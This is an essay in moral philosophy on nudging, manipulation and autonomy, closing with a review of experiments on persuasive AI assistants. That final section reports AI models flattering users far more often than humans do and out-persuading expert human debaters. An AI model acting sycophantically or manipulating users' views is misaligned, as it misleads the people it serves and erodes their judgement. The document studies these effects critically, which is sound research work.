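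### Whether the comparison returns

Although Enoch does without a nudge-free baseline, he repeatedly compares nudged choices with un-nudged ones. He imagines an employer who gives her staff good reasons to save for retirement, but in a deep voice because she believes people trust deep voices. He says their choice is partly their own, but less autonomous than it would have been "but for the deep-voice manipulation". He also says that he is more autonomous when he picks the salad "in a scenario in which no nudging is going on" than in the canteen with the sign. He compares a government that nudges people to offset the effect of advertising with one that exposes the advertisers' tricks and explains how to avoid them. He also considers a customer who doesn't care which brand of chocolate he buys, and says that the nudge would have cut the link if the customer had cared.

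Enoch could reply that these comparisons only illustrate the point, and that he is measuring distance from an ideal. This reply partly succeeds, because an ideal doesn't depend on what the owner would otherwise have done with the bacon. We can say that one archer's hit owed more to skill than another's, or that one diner's restraint was more his own doing than another's, without asking what either would have done on a different day. He can therefore describe levels of autonomy, including intermediate ones, without a baseline.

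But a nudge can only sever a link that would otherwise have been there. If the kosher diner would have given in with the bacon at eye level, there was no link to sever. Without the nudge he would have had only sovereignty, and with it he also has non-alienation, so on Enoch's own scheme he seems better off. If he would have resisted, he would have had the full achievement without the nudge. The nudge may have deprived him of that, but it didn't change what he ate, because his willpower was ready to keep him from the bacon if the low shelf hadn't, much as the sales agent was ready to fill in Tom's form.

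Enoch says we often can't tell which of these diners we are dealing with, because the evidence about eye-level displays is statistical. He thinks the nudge can still be salient enough to spoil the explanation. That is plausible as a claim that both men fall short of an ideal, but it doesn't show that the nudge reduced the autonomy of both. Enoch allows that a nudge can be good for someone's autonomy overall and still fall short of the ideal, so his thesis that nudging always "upsets" autonomy is compatible with some nudges increasing it.

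He also brings comparisons back when he says how large the shortfall is. He suggests that a nudge threatens autonomy more when behavioural research finds it has a larger effect. If nearly everyone stays in a pension plan simply because it is the default, their own control explains very little of their saving. But the size of an effect is a difference between two arrangements. In the invented canteen figures, the same salad display had an effect of 10, 15 or 30 points depending on what would have replaced it. If no arrangement is the natural one to compare with, it is hard to see which of these figures measures the shortfall.

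Enoch could drop effect sizes and rely on salience alone, but what is salient depends on what people regard as normal. He mentions in a note that his idea might be restated in terms of normal and abnormal causes, which would make the normal course of events a baseline again. His exception raises the same problem. Where everyone takes constant nudging for granted, a good explanation of what someone chose might not mention the nudge. A canteen could then reduce the apparent loss of autonomy by nudging so often that nobody remarks on it. Enoch thinks only contexts relevant to the person's own autonomy should count, but he admits he isn't sure how to specify them.

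Enoch discusses another odd consequence. If resisting temptation without help is the greater achievement, perhaps the owner should put the bacon at eye level so that the diner gets full credit for resisting it. Enoch answers that autonomy is usually a by-product of doing other things and a poor thing to aim at, and that other reasons may outweigh this one. He adds that some people do welcome challenges. His answer seems right, but it means a critic can't conclude that the owner should move the bacon just because the low shelf denies the diner the full achievement.

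### Nudging someone who reasons well

Enoch doesn't think it matters whether a nudge exploits poor reasoning. Even if a person reasons better under the nudge, the nudger may have taken over part of the explanation. Others think good reasoning decides the matter. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that a person can reason well while being nudged, and so can still guide her own actions.

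Parmer thinks nudges work through heuristics, which are simple rules for deciding based on a few considerations. Two examples are taking the first option that is good enough and doing nothing if you don't know enough to choose. He defines a nudge as any feature of a situation that lets someone use a rule she already tends to use. A row of dishes lets her take the first good one, and a default lets her do nothing. His definition is wider than the usual one because nobody needs to have planned the feature. She can also start to apply the rule and then stop, so a nudge doesn't determine what she does.

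For her to reason well, the rule has to be a good one in her situation, and she has to be able to drop it when she sees reason to. Parmer argues that a rule can be good even if it ignores most of the relevant facts, because a rule is good for someone only if she can use it, and nobody at a lunch counter can weigh everything. Keeping a pension default is sensible if an expert chose it as a recommendation, but less sensible if she suspects that the firm chose it for its own profit, and then she should be able to set the rule aside.

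He also concedes that a rule can produce good choices without being a good rule for the person who follows it. Suppose the order of names on a ballot happened to match the quality of the candidates, though no voter knew it. Someone who picked the first name would choose well, but she wouldn't regard coming first as a reason to vote for anybody. Parmer therefore recommends nudges that engage a person's view of her reasons. Taking the first dish that is good enough meets this standard, because the diner has to judge whether it is good enough.

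Parmer wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had directly tested whether people can drop the rule. If their doubts made no difference to whether they followed it, the charge that nudging undermines self-guidance would be much stronger. An experimenter could test this with something like the notice about yesterday's salad.

That test uses a counterfactual that changes the diner's reasons rather than removing the display. The same is true when we ask how easily someone can resist a nudge. Gabriel De Marco and Thomas Douglas argue that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. For example, a diner who is allergic to the dressing may walk past the salad without noticing that anyone has placed it to catch her eye, and she would have done so however cleverly they had placed it. If De Marco and Douglas are right, the hidden-influence view conflates two worries, that an influence is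 hard to discover and that it is hard to resist. A sign at the door might give the diner another reason to resist, such as distrust of the management, but she would leave the salad alone without it.

We can therefore learn whether a nudged choice responds to reasons without asking what the person would have done without the nudge. But we still can't tell whether the nudge made her less responsive to them. A diner who drops her rule for choosing a dish whenever she has a strong reason to may count as reasoning well. Yet if the dishes had been in another order, she might have compared them all and responded to weaker reasons too.

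Parmer thinks a nudge can manipulate people even when they reason well. He imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and less profitable ones, which are better and cost about the same, by the tills. Many shoppers take the first snack that is good enough. By Parmer's standards they are reasoning well, and the grocer relies on this. Parmer thinks the manipulation works even better on shoppers who fully identify with their motives, because they have no wish to interfere with those motives. He concludes that the grocer leaves the shoppers' self-guidance intact but undermines some other part of their autonomy, and he doesn't settle which part.

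Several accounts of manipulation have trouble explaining the grocer's case. He doesn't put pressure on anyone or bypass anyone's judgement. The shoppers' belief that the snack is good enough is true, so Noggle would have to find the fault in where they direct their attention. The hidden-influence view fits best, though a sign explaining the layout wouldn't obviously make the layout fair. The influence seems objectionable because the grocer uses his control over the shop to direct the shoppers' reasoning to his own ends, and they have no say in it. Schmidt's idea of alien control describes this better than an account that looks for a defect in how the shoppers think.

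Engelen and Nys would ask instead whether a nudge keeps people within their "perimeters of autonomy", the range of choices that fit their broader values. On their view, an owner who steers the kosher diner from bacon to an omelette doesn't reduce his autonomy, because only the omelette is within his perimeters. Enoch thinks the owner takes part in an achievement that should have been the diner's alone. The disagreement hardly matters if the owner steers him from one kosher dish to another and he has no preference between them, because Enoch thinks autonomy in such trivial choices may have little or no value.

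The perimeters give a clear result without a baseline, since whether an omelette is kosher doesn't depend on last year's counter or on what else the owner might have done. But we can't judge whether a process was acceptable from its outcome alone. If a shopper would be content with either of the grocer's snacks, both are within her perimeters, whatever method the grocer uses to influence her choice. Likewise, if a low shelf and the drug that Douglas imagined spraying into the air both lead the kosher diner to the vegetables, the perimeters don't distinguish between them.

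### Experiments on bypassing and responsibility

Philosophers on all sides of this debate appeal to intuitions about whether a process leaves a person's action her own. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation produce these intuitions. They ran seven online experiments with 480 participants each, using six stories in which one event leads to another and somebody dies. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks over a table to kill Cedric, who is sitting opposite. In a contrasting version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded.

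Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the businessman caused the death, deserved blame, acted of his own free will and was morally responsible. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. When the businessman intended the death, his average rating was 2.21 points lower with the scheming tourist than with the pigeon.

The tourist and the pigeon differ in many ways, so the later experiments added one difference at a time. Three of these had no significant effect on the businessman's rating: whether a human or a non-human set off the chain, whether the tourist dropped the nut on purpose, and whether he foresaw what the businessman would do. Three other features lowered the rating.

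| What the tourist does in addition | Businessman's rating without it | Businessman's rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends the businessman's action | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Uses the drug to bypass the businessman's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The ratings in the table average over all six stories, and the last two rows cover only versions in which the businessman himself intends the death. In those versions, bypassing was the only feature that took his average below 4, the middle of the scale. Small differences between the experiments deserve some caution, because the businessman's rating differed even in a condition that both of the last two rows include. When the tourist intended the death but dropped only a nut, the businessman's rating was 4.87 in one experiment and 5.42 in the other. That 0.55-point gap is about as large as the whole effect of intending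 the death, but much smaller than the effect of bypassing, which was 1.79 points within a single experiment.

Murray and Lombrozo also found that, in several experiments, participants held the tourist less responsible when the businessman intended the death, although the businessman acted later and couldn't have influenced him. Part of the apparent effect of manipulation may therefore come from two people sharing responsibility for the same result. The tourist's conduct affected the businessman's rating significantly more than the businessman's conduct affected the tourist's only in the experiments with bypassing.

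These results give Enoch some support. The tourist's intentions lowered the businessman's rating even when the physical events stayed the same, just as the canteen owner's plan matters on Enoch's account even if the bacon is on the same shelf. But responsibility for a killing isn't the same as autonomy in choosing lunch. A salad display also resembles the nut more than the pill, since it changes a person's surroundings and leaves her to react. Participants still held the businessman largely responsible when the tourist used the nut. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that some nudges may involve a less direct form of bypassing, but they didn't test any nudges.

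Murray and Lombrozo explain the results counterfactually. They propose that people assign responsibility for an outcome according to how robustly it depends on what someone wants across a range of possible situations. People who intend an outcome tend to bring it about even if circumstances change, as Romeo would look for a way round a wall between him and Juliet. When the tourist plans the killing and controls the businessman's desires, Cedric's death depends more on what the tourist wants and less on what the businessman would otherwise have wanted. Murray and Lombrozo varied intentions and methods, not robustness itself, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, people who say they object only to how an influence works are also relying on a sense of what would have happened in other circumstances, though they consider many alternatives rather than a single baseline.

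## Endorsement by the earlier, later or better-informed self

Asking someone whether a nudge reduced her autonomy might be a simpler way to find out. On endorsement theories such as Frankfurt's and Dworkin's, her approval helps determine how autonomous she is. People who hold other theories may still think she deserves the last word on whether someone has interfered with her.

But an influence can change the person who judges it. The meat lover who took the vegetarian dish because of a nudge, and then came to like the dish, might have objected to the nudge beforehand but welcomed it a month later. If he then learned how the canteen had arranged the dishes to steer him, he might object again. We would still have to choose a baseline, this time by deciding which of these judgements counts.

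We also have to decide whether we are asking if the person approves of the result or new preference itself, or of the way it came about. A woman whose brother lied to get her to a doctor can be glad she went and still resent the lie.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the goal is welfare, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect way to tell whether a nudge has achieved it. Their criterion doesn't test autonomy, since someone could think herself better off with a guardian making all her decisions. But the same questions arise if we ask whether she approves of how someone influenced her.

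The test gives a clear answer when the earlier and later selves agree, as they often do. Sunstein describes Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text reminders, and he is glad to get them. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and hasn't managed to quit. He can't bear the pictures of diseased smokers that the government puts on cigarette packets, so he stops, and he is glad too. Luke only needs a reminder, while Ted needs help with self-control, but both men wanted the result before the nudge and approve of it afterwards.

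It is unclear how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. The economist Robert Sugden replies that this is a very low threshold, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools that restrain them. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers were locking about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button", or roughly one for every 900 users. That figure may be too low, since a gambler with little self-control might never press the button.

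The test is ambiguous when a nudge changes what someone wants. In Sunstein's example, Jonathan likes to phone friends and do business while driving. A set of vivid warnings makes him stop, and he now can't imagine why anyone would take the risk. The earlier Jonathan would say the warnings took away something he enjoyed, but the later Jonathan would say he is better off because of them.

### Asking her beforehand

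The main advantage of having the earlier self judge an influence is that the influence hasn't yet shaped her judgment. Asking her also protects her plans. If, before seeing the pictures, Ted wanted help to quit, a critic who thinks the pictures bypassed his reason has to explain why he wasn't entitled to that help.

The earlier self's endorsement is a poor test when a person has something to learn. Suppose someone had asked Pat, the grandfather who believes that children need married parents, whether he wanted to spend a summer with his son's family, knowing that it might change his mind. He could well have refused, even though a summer that got him to reconsider would make him more autonomous on Niker and colleagues' account. The same may be true of Jonathan, if the warnings taught him how dangerous his calls were and didn't merely frighten him.

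Some people have no earlier judgement about the choice they are influenced to make. Sunstein imagines a woman, Mary, whose insurer enrols her by default in a Bronze health plan, which is cheaper but covers less, and who comes to prefer it. If the default had been the more expensive Gold plan, she would have come to prefer Gold. She had no preference before being enrolled in either case, so neither default overrode her wishes.

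Some people can't know what they are being asked to approve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, some experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, teach a person what something is like in a way that nothing else could, and also change her core preferences or goals. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that Thaler and Sunstein's test gives no unique answer about such choices, because people may be happy whichever way they choose. A woman who can't decide whether to have children might be glad of either life, so a friend could steer her towards either one and expect her thanks.

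### Asking her afterwards

The later self knows things the earlier one didn't. Jonathan has tried driving without the phone, and he is the one who now has to live with the change. If he had hated it, his complaint would have carried a lot of weight.

A person's later approval of an influence can be weak evidence that it respected their autonomy. Sunstein recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, in which Winston Smith loves Big Brother after the Party has tortured him. If we asked only the later Winston, we would have to conclude that the Party had done him no wrong. The self-validation problem is that an influence strong enough to change someone's values can also make her approve of the change. Sunstein answers that a person's approval of the outcome is still highly relevant to her subjective welfare. That may be right, but it doesn't help with autonomy, because the Party produced Winston's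 approval by destroying his ability to disagree.

The problem is one of evidence. Approval is evidence that an influence left someone's autonomy intact only if she would have been less likely to approve otherwise. Suppose that 90% of people approve of a change in their values after a fair discussion, and 90% approve after thorough indoctrination. Learning that a particular woman approves then tells us nothing about which of them she went through. If only 30% approved after a clumsy attempt at indoctrination, her approval would make fair discussion three times as likely, relative to clumsy indoctrination, as we had thought before asking her. The later self is therefore a better judge of weak influences than of strong ones, which are the ones we have most reason to worry about. (This is also a reason for caution about users' favourable ratings of conversations in which an AI assistant may have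 disempowered them.)

Disapproval is still informative. Someone who objects to an influence after it has had ample opportunity to change her preferences has probably noticed something wrong with it, or at least with its result. Sunstein makes a similar point about Gretchen, who enjoyed high-calorie lunches until her employer made salad and fruit the most visible dishes. She now chooses salad and likes it. If she had disliked it, the nudge would have failed the test, so the test rules out some nudges even when it can't be used to choose among the rest. For that choice, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people select when they have to make an active choice. The latter is a counterfactual baseline based on other people's choices instead of Gretchen's own judgement.

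In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew tries to avoid relying on a single self's values. He draws on his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where he argues that someone facing a decision that may change her values should give weight to what her past, present and future selves value. On this view, a nudge isn't justified simply because the person is pleased with it after it has changed her values.

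A much simplified calculation shows how this might work for Gretchen. Suppose that before the redesign she rates a year of her old lunches at 8 out of 10 and a year of salads at 4. After the redesign, she rates the salads at 9. Without it, she would have gone on rating her old lunches at 8. Let *w* be the weight we give to her earlier self, and 1 − *w* the weight we give to whichever later self she becomes:

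- with the redesign: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*
- without the redesign: 8*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8

The redesign is the better option only if *w*, the weight given to the earlier Gretchen's objection, is below 0.2. Even a fairly small weight is therefore enough for her objection to outweigh the later Gretchen's enthusiasm.

Self-validation is weaker here but still possible. If the redesign had made Gretchen adore salad and rate it at 10, it would come out ahead for any *w* below a third. If the scale had no upper limit and she rated salad at 20, the redesign would come out ahead for any *w* below 0.75. The more an influence changes her values in its own favour, the more easily her later approval outweighs her earlier self's objections. The calculation also assumes that both Gretchens mean the same thing by 8, and it uses a counterfactual baseline, since it subtracts the value of the life she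 would have had without the redesign. It measures how good her lunches are by her own changing standards, so a high score wouldn't show that she had governed herself in coming to like salad.

### Telling her how it worked

A person may approve of an influence only because she doesn't know what it was. Suppose Tom, who signed the pension form without reading it, is happy with the Harbour fund until he learns that it pays Iris a commission for each new member, and then he objects. His pension hasn't changed, but his new judgement seems to deserve more trust because he knows more about what he is judging.

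Christman's historical theory makes this kind of informed judgement a condition of autonomy. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out the 2009 version, which applies to a person's basic values and commitments. To be autonomous with respect to a value, she must be competent to act on it and able to reflect on it critically. It must also be true that she would not be alienated from it if she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of how she acquired it. She is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that it can't be part of an acceptable story of her life. The reflection must also be free of distortion.

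The condition is hypothetical, so she doesn't have to carry out the reflection. She also doesn't have to be enthusiastic about the value. A nurse who sometimes resents her sense of duty can still govern herself by it, as long as she wouldn't want to repudiate it. Christman thinks requiring wholehearted endorsement would exclude too many ordinary people, since nearly everyone has some inner conflict.

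One condition of Christman's earlier account, as Mele quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, was instead that the person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. A girl who fought her parents' attempts to make her musical, but now loves to play the piano, seems to fail this earlier condition because she resisted at the time. She may pass the later one if she can look back on the lessons without wanting to disown the result. Although both conditions consider how she came by the desire, they rely on the responses of different selves.

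Quante objects that Christman wavers between ruling out any alienation and ruling out only deep alienation. The first reading makes the test as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement it was meant to replace. The second seems too weak, because it excludes little more than people who can't present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others. Quante also points out that when a person hasn't reflected, an onlooker has to imagine the result, so the final judgment may depend on someone else's picture of her. Quante proposes treating people as autonomous unless there is a specific challenge to their autonomy.

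A thorough influence could still pass Christman's test. A religious community might recruit a lonely student through weeks of little sleep and constant praise, while teaching him that exhaustion clears the mind of selfish thoughts. Years later he learns exactly how the community recruits people. He isn't shocked, because he now believes that this is how anyone comes to see the truth. He understands the process and feels no alienation from his faith, but he is judging the process by standards it gave him.

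Pat may pass too, for a different reason. His honestly acquired belief about marriage would fit easily into the story of his life. According to a review of Christman's book *The Politics of Persons*, his account does not require a person to be psychologically able to revise her commitments. Christman wants to allow for people whose commitments define them completely. The drawback is that the informed self can approve of a belief that no evidence would change.

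### Attempts to avoid self-validation

Consent beforehand is an obvious way to stop an influence from producing its own approval. If Luke signs up for the text messages, his agreement can't be a result of them. Unlike a guess about his earlier preferences, consent also lets him set terms, such as one message a day, and withdraw.

Prior consent uses a temporal baseline because it gives authority to an earlier self, and it assumes that this self was fit to grant permission. But a gambler may hand control of his accounts to his wife the morning after a terrible loss, when shame makes almost any restriction look wise. Someone may also have nudged him into consenting, perhaps with a pre-ticked box on a form, and we would then have to ask whether he consented to that nudge, and so on. Consent can also authorise influence that makes a person less responsive to evidence, as it would if Pat at forty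 had asked his friends to talk him out of any later doubts about marriage.

Another repair is to require that the person reflect free of the influence she is judging. Christman's ban on distorting factors has this purpose. This requirement works well when an influence's effect ends once the influence is removed. For example, a patient whose doctor has pressed her to take a drug can think it over away from him and find out whether she still wants it.

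The student's case is harder. If freeing him from the influence means letting him sleep and taking him away from the people who praise him, he may still approve, because he has kept the values they gave him. If it also means removing those values, the judge is either his earlier self or the self he would have been if he had never met the community, so the baseline is again temporal or counterfactual. The brainwashed philosopher Beth raises the same difficulty. One could say instead that the student's new standards distort his reflection however he came by them, but that requires an account of how he ought to reflect, which is closer to a moralized baseline.

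We might also check whether her approval lasts. Sunstein's example of Thomas shows why this could help. Thomas is unsure about an operation, and his doctor persuades him to have it by stressing how much he could lose without it. In a parallel world, the doctor stresses how much he could lose by having it, and Thomas declines. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be content either way. Sugden answers that Thomas's preference may depend on context, not just on time. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that presents the same facts the other way round and wish he had refused. His approval in the doctor's office would then reflect the doctor's wording more than his own values.

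If Thomas still approved after hearing both versions, that would be much better evidence. But the value of waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. Someone who waits a year while every website and clinic repeats the doctor's framing hasn't had the chance to change their mind. A test of stability therefore assumes that the influence has stopped or that the person has met serious alternatives to it. This is a counterfactual baseline, because it compares the person's judgement under that influence with their judgement in other conditions.

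Even lasting approval in varied conditions isn't enough to establish autonomy. Pat kept the same belief for fifty years, despite a family that seemed to disprove it. Autonomy doesn't require stability either. A woman who thinks carefully about an operation may change her mind three times because the considerations are finely balanced.

### Which influences people object to

In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) tested which everyday influences people regard as undue, that is, as undermining a person's control over her decision. They recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid jobs and asked each to read one short story and imagine being the person in it.

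In one scenario, a man sways the respondent against re-electing a mayor. He either does or doesn't give reasons, and he is either a close friend who shares her worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview she doesn't know. In the other, a local health centre recommends an app that gets her to eat better. The app either sends text messages with reasons or flashes subliminal pictures of healthy food, and the respondent is either a "health nut" who uses the centre regularly and trusts its aims or someone who has never used it. Respondents rated how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence was from 1 to 100. Niker, Reiner and Felsen excluded people who misperceived the scenario, which left 403 for the voting scenario and 428 for the eating scenario. Keeping those people in gave similar results.

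A follow-up with 382 people separately varied whether the respondent knew the man well and whether she knew that he shared her worldview. Both had been true of the friend.

Every comparison went in the expected direction and was statistically significant. The table gives minimum effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The minimums, rounded down, follow from the published p-values and sample sizes, because a *t*-test on *N* people implies a *d* of at least 2*t*/√*N*.

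| Comparison | Less objectionable | Less manipulative | More welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting: reasons rather than none | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Voting: like-minded friend rather than acquaintance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Eating: reasons rather than subliminal pictures | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Eating: trusted centre rather than unfamiliar one | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Follow-up: well-known man rather than unfamiliar one | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
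| Follow-up: shared worldview rather than unknown one | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Reasons mattered more in the voting scenario, and the source mattered more in the eating scenario. Respondents found subliminal pictures from the trusted centre somewhat less objectionable, and more welcome, than reasoned messages from the unfamiliar one, but they did not find them less manipulative. The source mattered both to respondents who leaned towards individualism and to those who leaned towards community.

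Niker, Reiner and Felsen explain this by "preauthorization", in which a person gives certain others easier access to her decisions because she knows they share her outlook. This resembles prior consent, though she may never have put it into words. The eating scenario gives this explanation only mixed support. A health nut presumably wants to eat well already, so she may welcome the app because it serves her goal rather than because she trusts the centre. The follow-up is better evidence because it varied worldview separately from familiarity. Even so, a respondent might expect a man who shares her worldview to recommend the vote she would have preferred anyway.

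None of the groups read a story without an influence, so the ratings show which influences people mind more, not whether any of them reduced autonomy. The respondents also knew exactly how the app worked and had never been influenced by it, whereas someone who had really spent a month with the subliminal pictures would have been influenced without knowing how.

Trust can itself result from influence. Niker, Reiner and Felsen suggest that people are less sceptical of sources they have preauthorized, and that this may help to create echo chambers, in which people give extra credence to those who share their views and discount everyone else. If a source has gradually led someone to adopt its worldview, she would then be more willing to accept its next influence and less inclined to call it undue.

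## What experiments on persuasive AI assistants compare

To find out how an influence affects people, rather than how they rate a description of it, researchers usually run a randomized experiment. They randomly assign participants to either the influence or a control condition, which is whatever the comparison group receives instead. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so a later difference between their average outcomes estimates the influence's effect.

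Experiments on persuasive AI assistants estimate the counterfactual difference averaged over a group. As with the salad display, the size of the effect depends on the alternative, so each comparison measures the effect relative to only one alternative. Researchers have compared these assistants with no message, a fixed text, human persuaders and other versions of the same assistant.

### No message, or a fixed one

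The simplest control is a group that no one tries to persuade. Some researchers have this group chat with an assistant about an unrelated topic, so that both groups spend a similar amount of time chatting and differ mainly in whether the assistant tried to persuade them.

Ben Tappin, who studies persuasion at the London School of Economics, summarizes such comparisons in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, an essay from around mid-2026. He reports that recent assistants have a consistently large effect on political opinions compared with no persuasion. The effect is smaller compared with a static persuasive text, such as a campaign email, and he describes the evidence as mixed on whether assistants are more persuasive than video advertisements.

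He finds a similar pattern in experiments on knowledge. People who used ChatGPT to explore questions about crime rates and vaccine safety formed more accurate beliefs than people who did not explore them, but did no better than people who searched the internet themselves. Chatbots sometimes did as well as or better than material written by experts, and sometimes worse. Most of these experiments used now-outdated versions of ChatGPT, so the differences may now be larger or smaller.

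Comparing the assistant with no message is right for a voter whom no campaign would otherwise have reached. But if the voter would otherwise have received an email, this comparison overstates the assistant's effect by including persuasion that the email would have achieved anyway.

### A human persuader

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was an AI model instructed to persuade with information, a human persuader, or ChatGPT for a neutral chat about a non-political topic. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told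 participants whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders included ordinary members of an online survey panel, selected laypeople, competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and 43 returned for a second round after coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The 19 canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The best persuaders in each group, except the ordinary panel members, could win up to £1,000.

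| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate calculation, in which its lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

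In every row, the two numbers add up to the AI's effect compared with the neutral chat, about 13 or 14 points. Compared with a human persuader, the same kind of AI conversation has an effect of 4 to 8 points. If an elite debater would otherwise have talked to the participants, almost two thirds of the average change in their opinions would have happened without the AI.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

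In his essay, Tappin wrote that reliable evidence was still lacking on whether current models could persuade people better than advertisements, or than trained and motivated people such as doorstep canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues, including Tappin, supply a good part of that evidence. But their canvassers had to type to strangers, which they don't normally do, and this may be why they did worse than the debaters. They also had to compose every message on the spot because the software blocked pasting. Canvassers might do better on a doorstep, and the experiments did not include advertisements.

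The effects also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. In the conversations this follow-up covered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

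### Two versions of one assistant

Comparing two versions of an assistant can isolate the feature that makes it persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of their AI models to roughly the speed and length of the coached debaters' replies. These models averaged 55 words per reply after about 92 seconds, while the unlimited models answered almost at once with about 294 words. The limited models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited ones and tied with the debaters. They also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver.

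Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of comparison in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, to study sycophancy, an AI assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. They first measured how common sycophancy is, and reported that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The humans in this comparison were strangers to the person asking for advice. Their answers were mostly top-rated Reddit replies, plus a few by professional advice columnists. For a second set, Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human answers never sided with the writer, while the models did 51% of the time.

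The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), puts the rate of affirmation in replies to general requests for advice at 39% for humans and between 77% and 94% for the models. On average, the models affirmed the user more than twice as often as humans did. These rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done, which excludes about two thirds of the human replies and more than half of each model's.

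Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of a Reddit post whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The instructions for the two versions differed only in these respects:

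| | Sycophantic version | Non-sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| View of the user's actions | "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" | "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" |
| Blame | "the user was not in the wrong" | "the user was in the wrong" |
| The user's choices | "made sense in context" | "did not make sense" |

Both versions also had instructions to be polite and empathic, stay on topic, and not suggest any action unless the user asked about one.

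After the live conversation, participants who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of being "in the right". They were also about 10% less willing to apologize, put things right or change their behaviour. The differences were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts: 62% and 43% for being in the right, and 28% and 21% for willingness to make amends.

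However, the non-sycophantic version had instructions to condemn whatever the user had done, so it was not neutral. The 25% difference implies average ratings of about 4.2 with the condemning version and 5.2 with the sycophantic one. If people who talked to nobody would have rated themselves at 4.2, flattery caused the whole difference, but if they would have rated themselves at 5.2, condemnation did. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it included no such group and collected ratings only after the conversation.

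### What the assistant replaces

Tappin argues that neither of the paper's comparisons shows what happens when people start taking their conflicts to an assistant. That would require comparing the assistant with whatever they would have done instead, which might have been confiding in a husband, a friend or a colleague, or brooding alone. For the average person, he writes, the alternative "is probably not Reddit, advice columnists, or AI instructed to condemn them". A loyal friend could well be more flattering than a sycophantic assistant, in which case using the assistant would make people less self-righteous than they would otherwise have been. He makes the same argument about trials of chatbots for loneliness and therapy.

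He compares this with testing a new drug. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the existing treatment, and doctors who already have a treatment need to know how the new drug compares with it. He thinks the right comparison depends on the purpose, and that someone who wants to know how assistants affect society should compare using them with what people would otherwise be doing.

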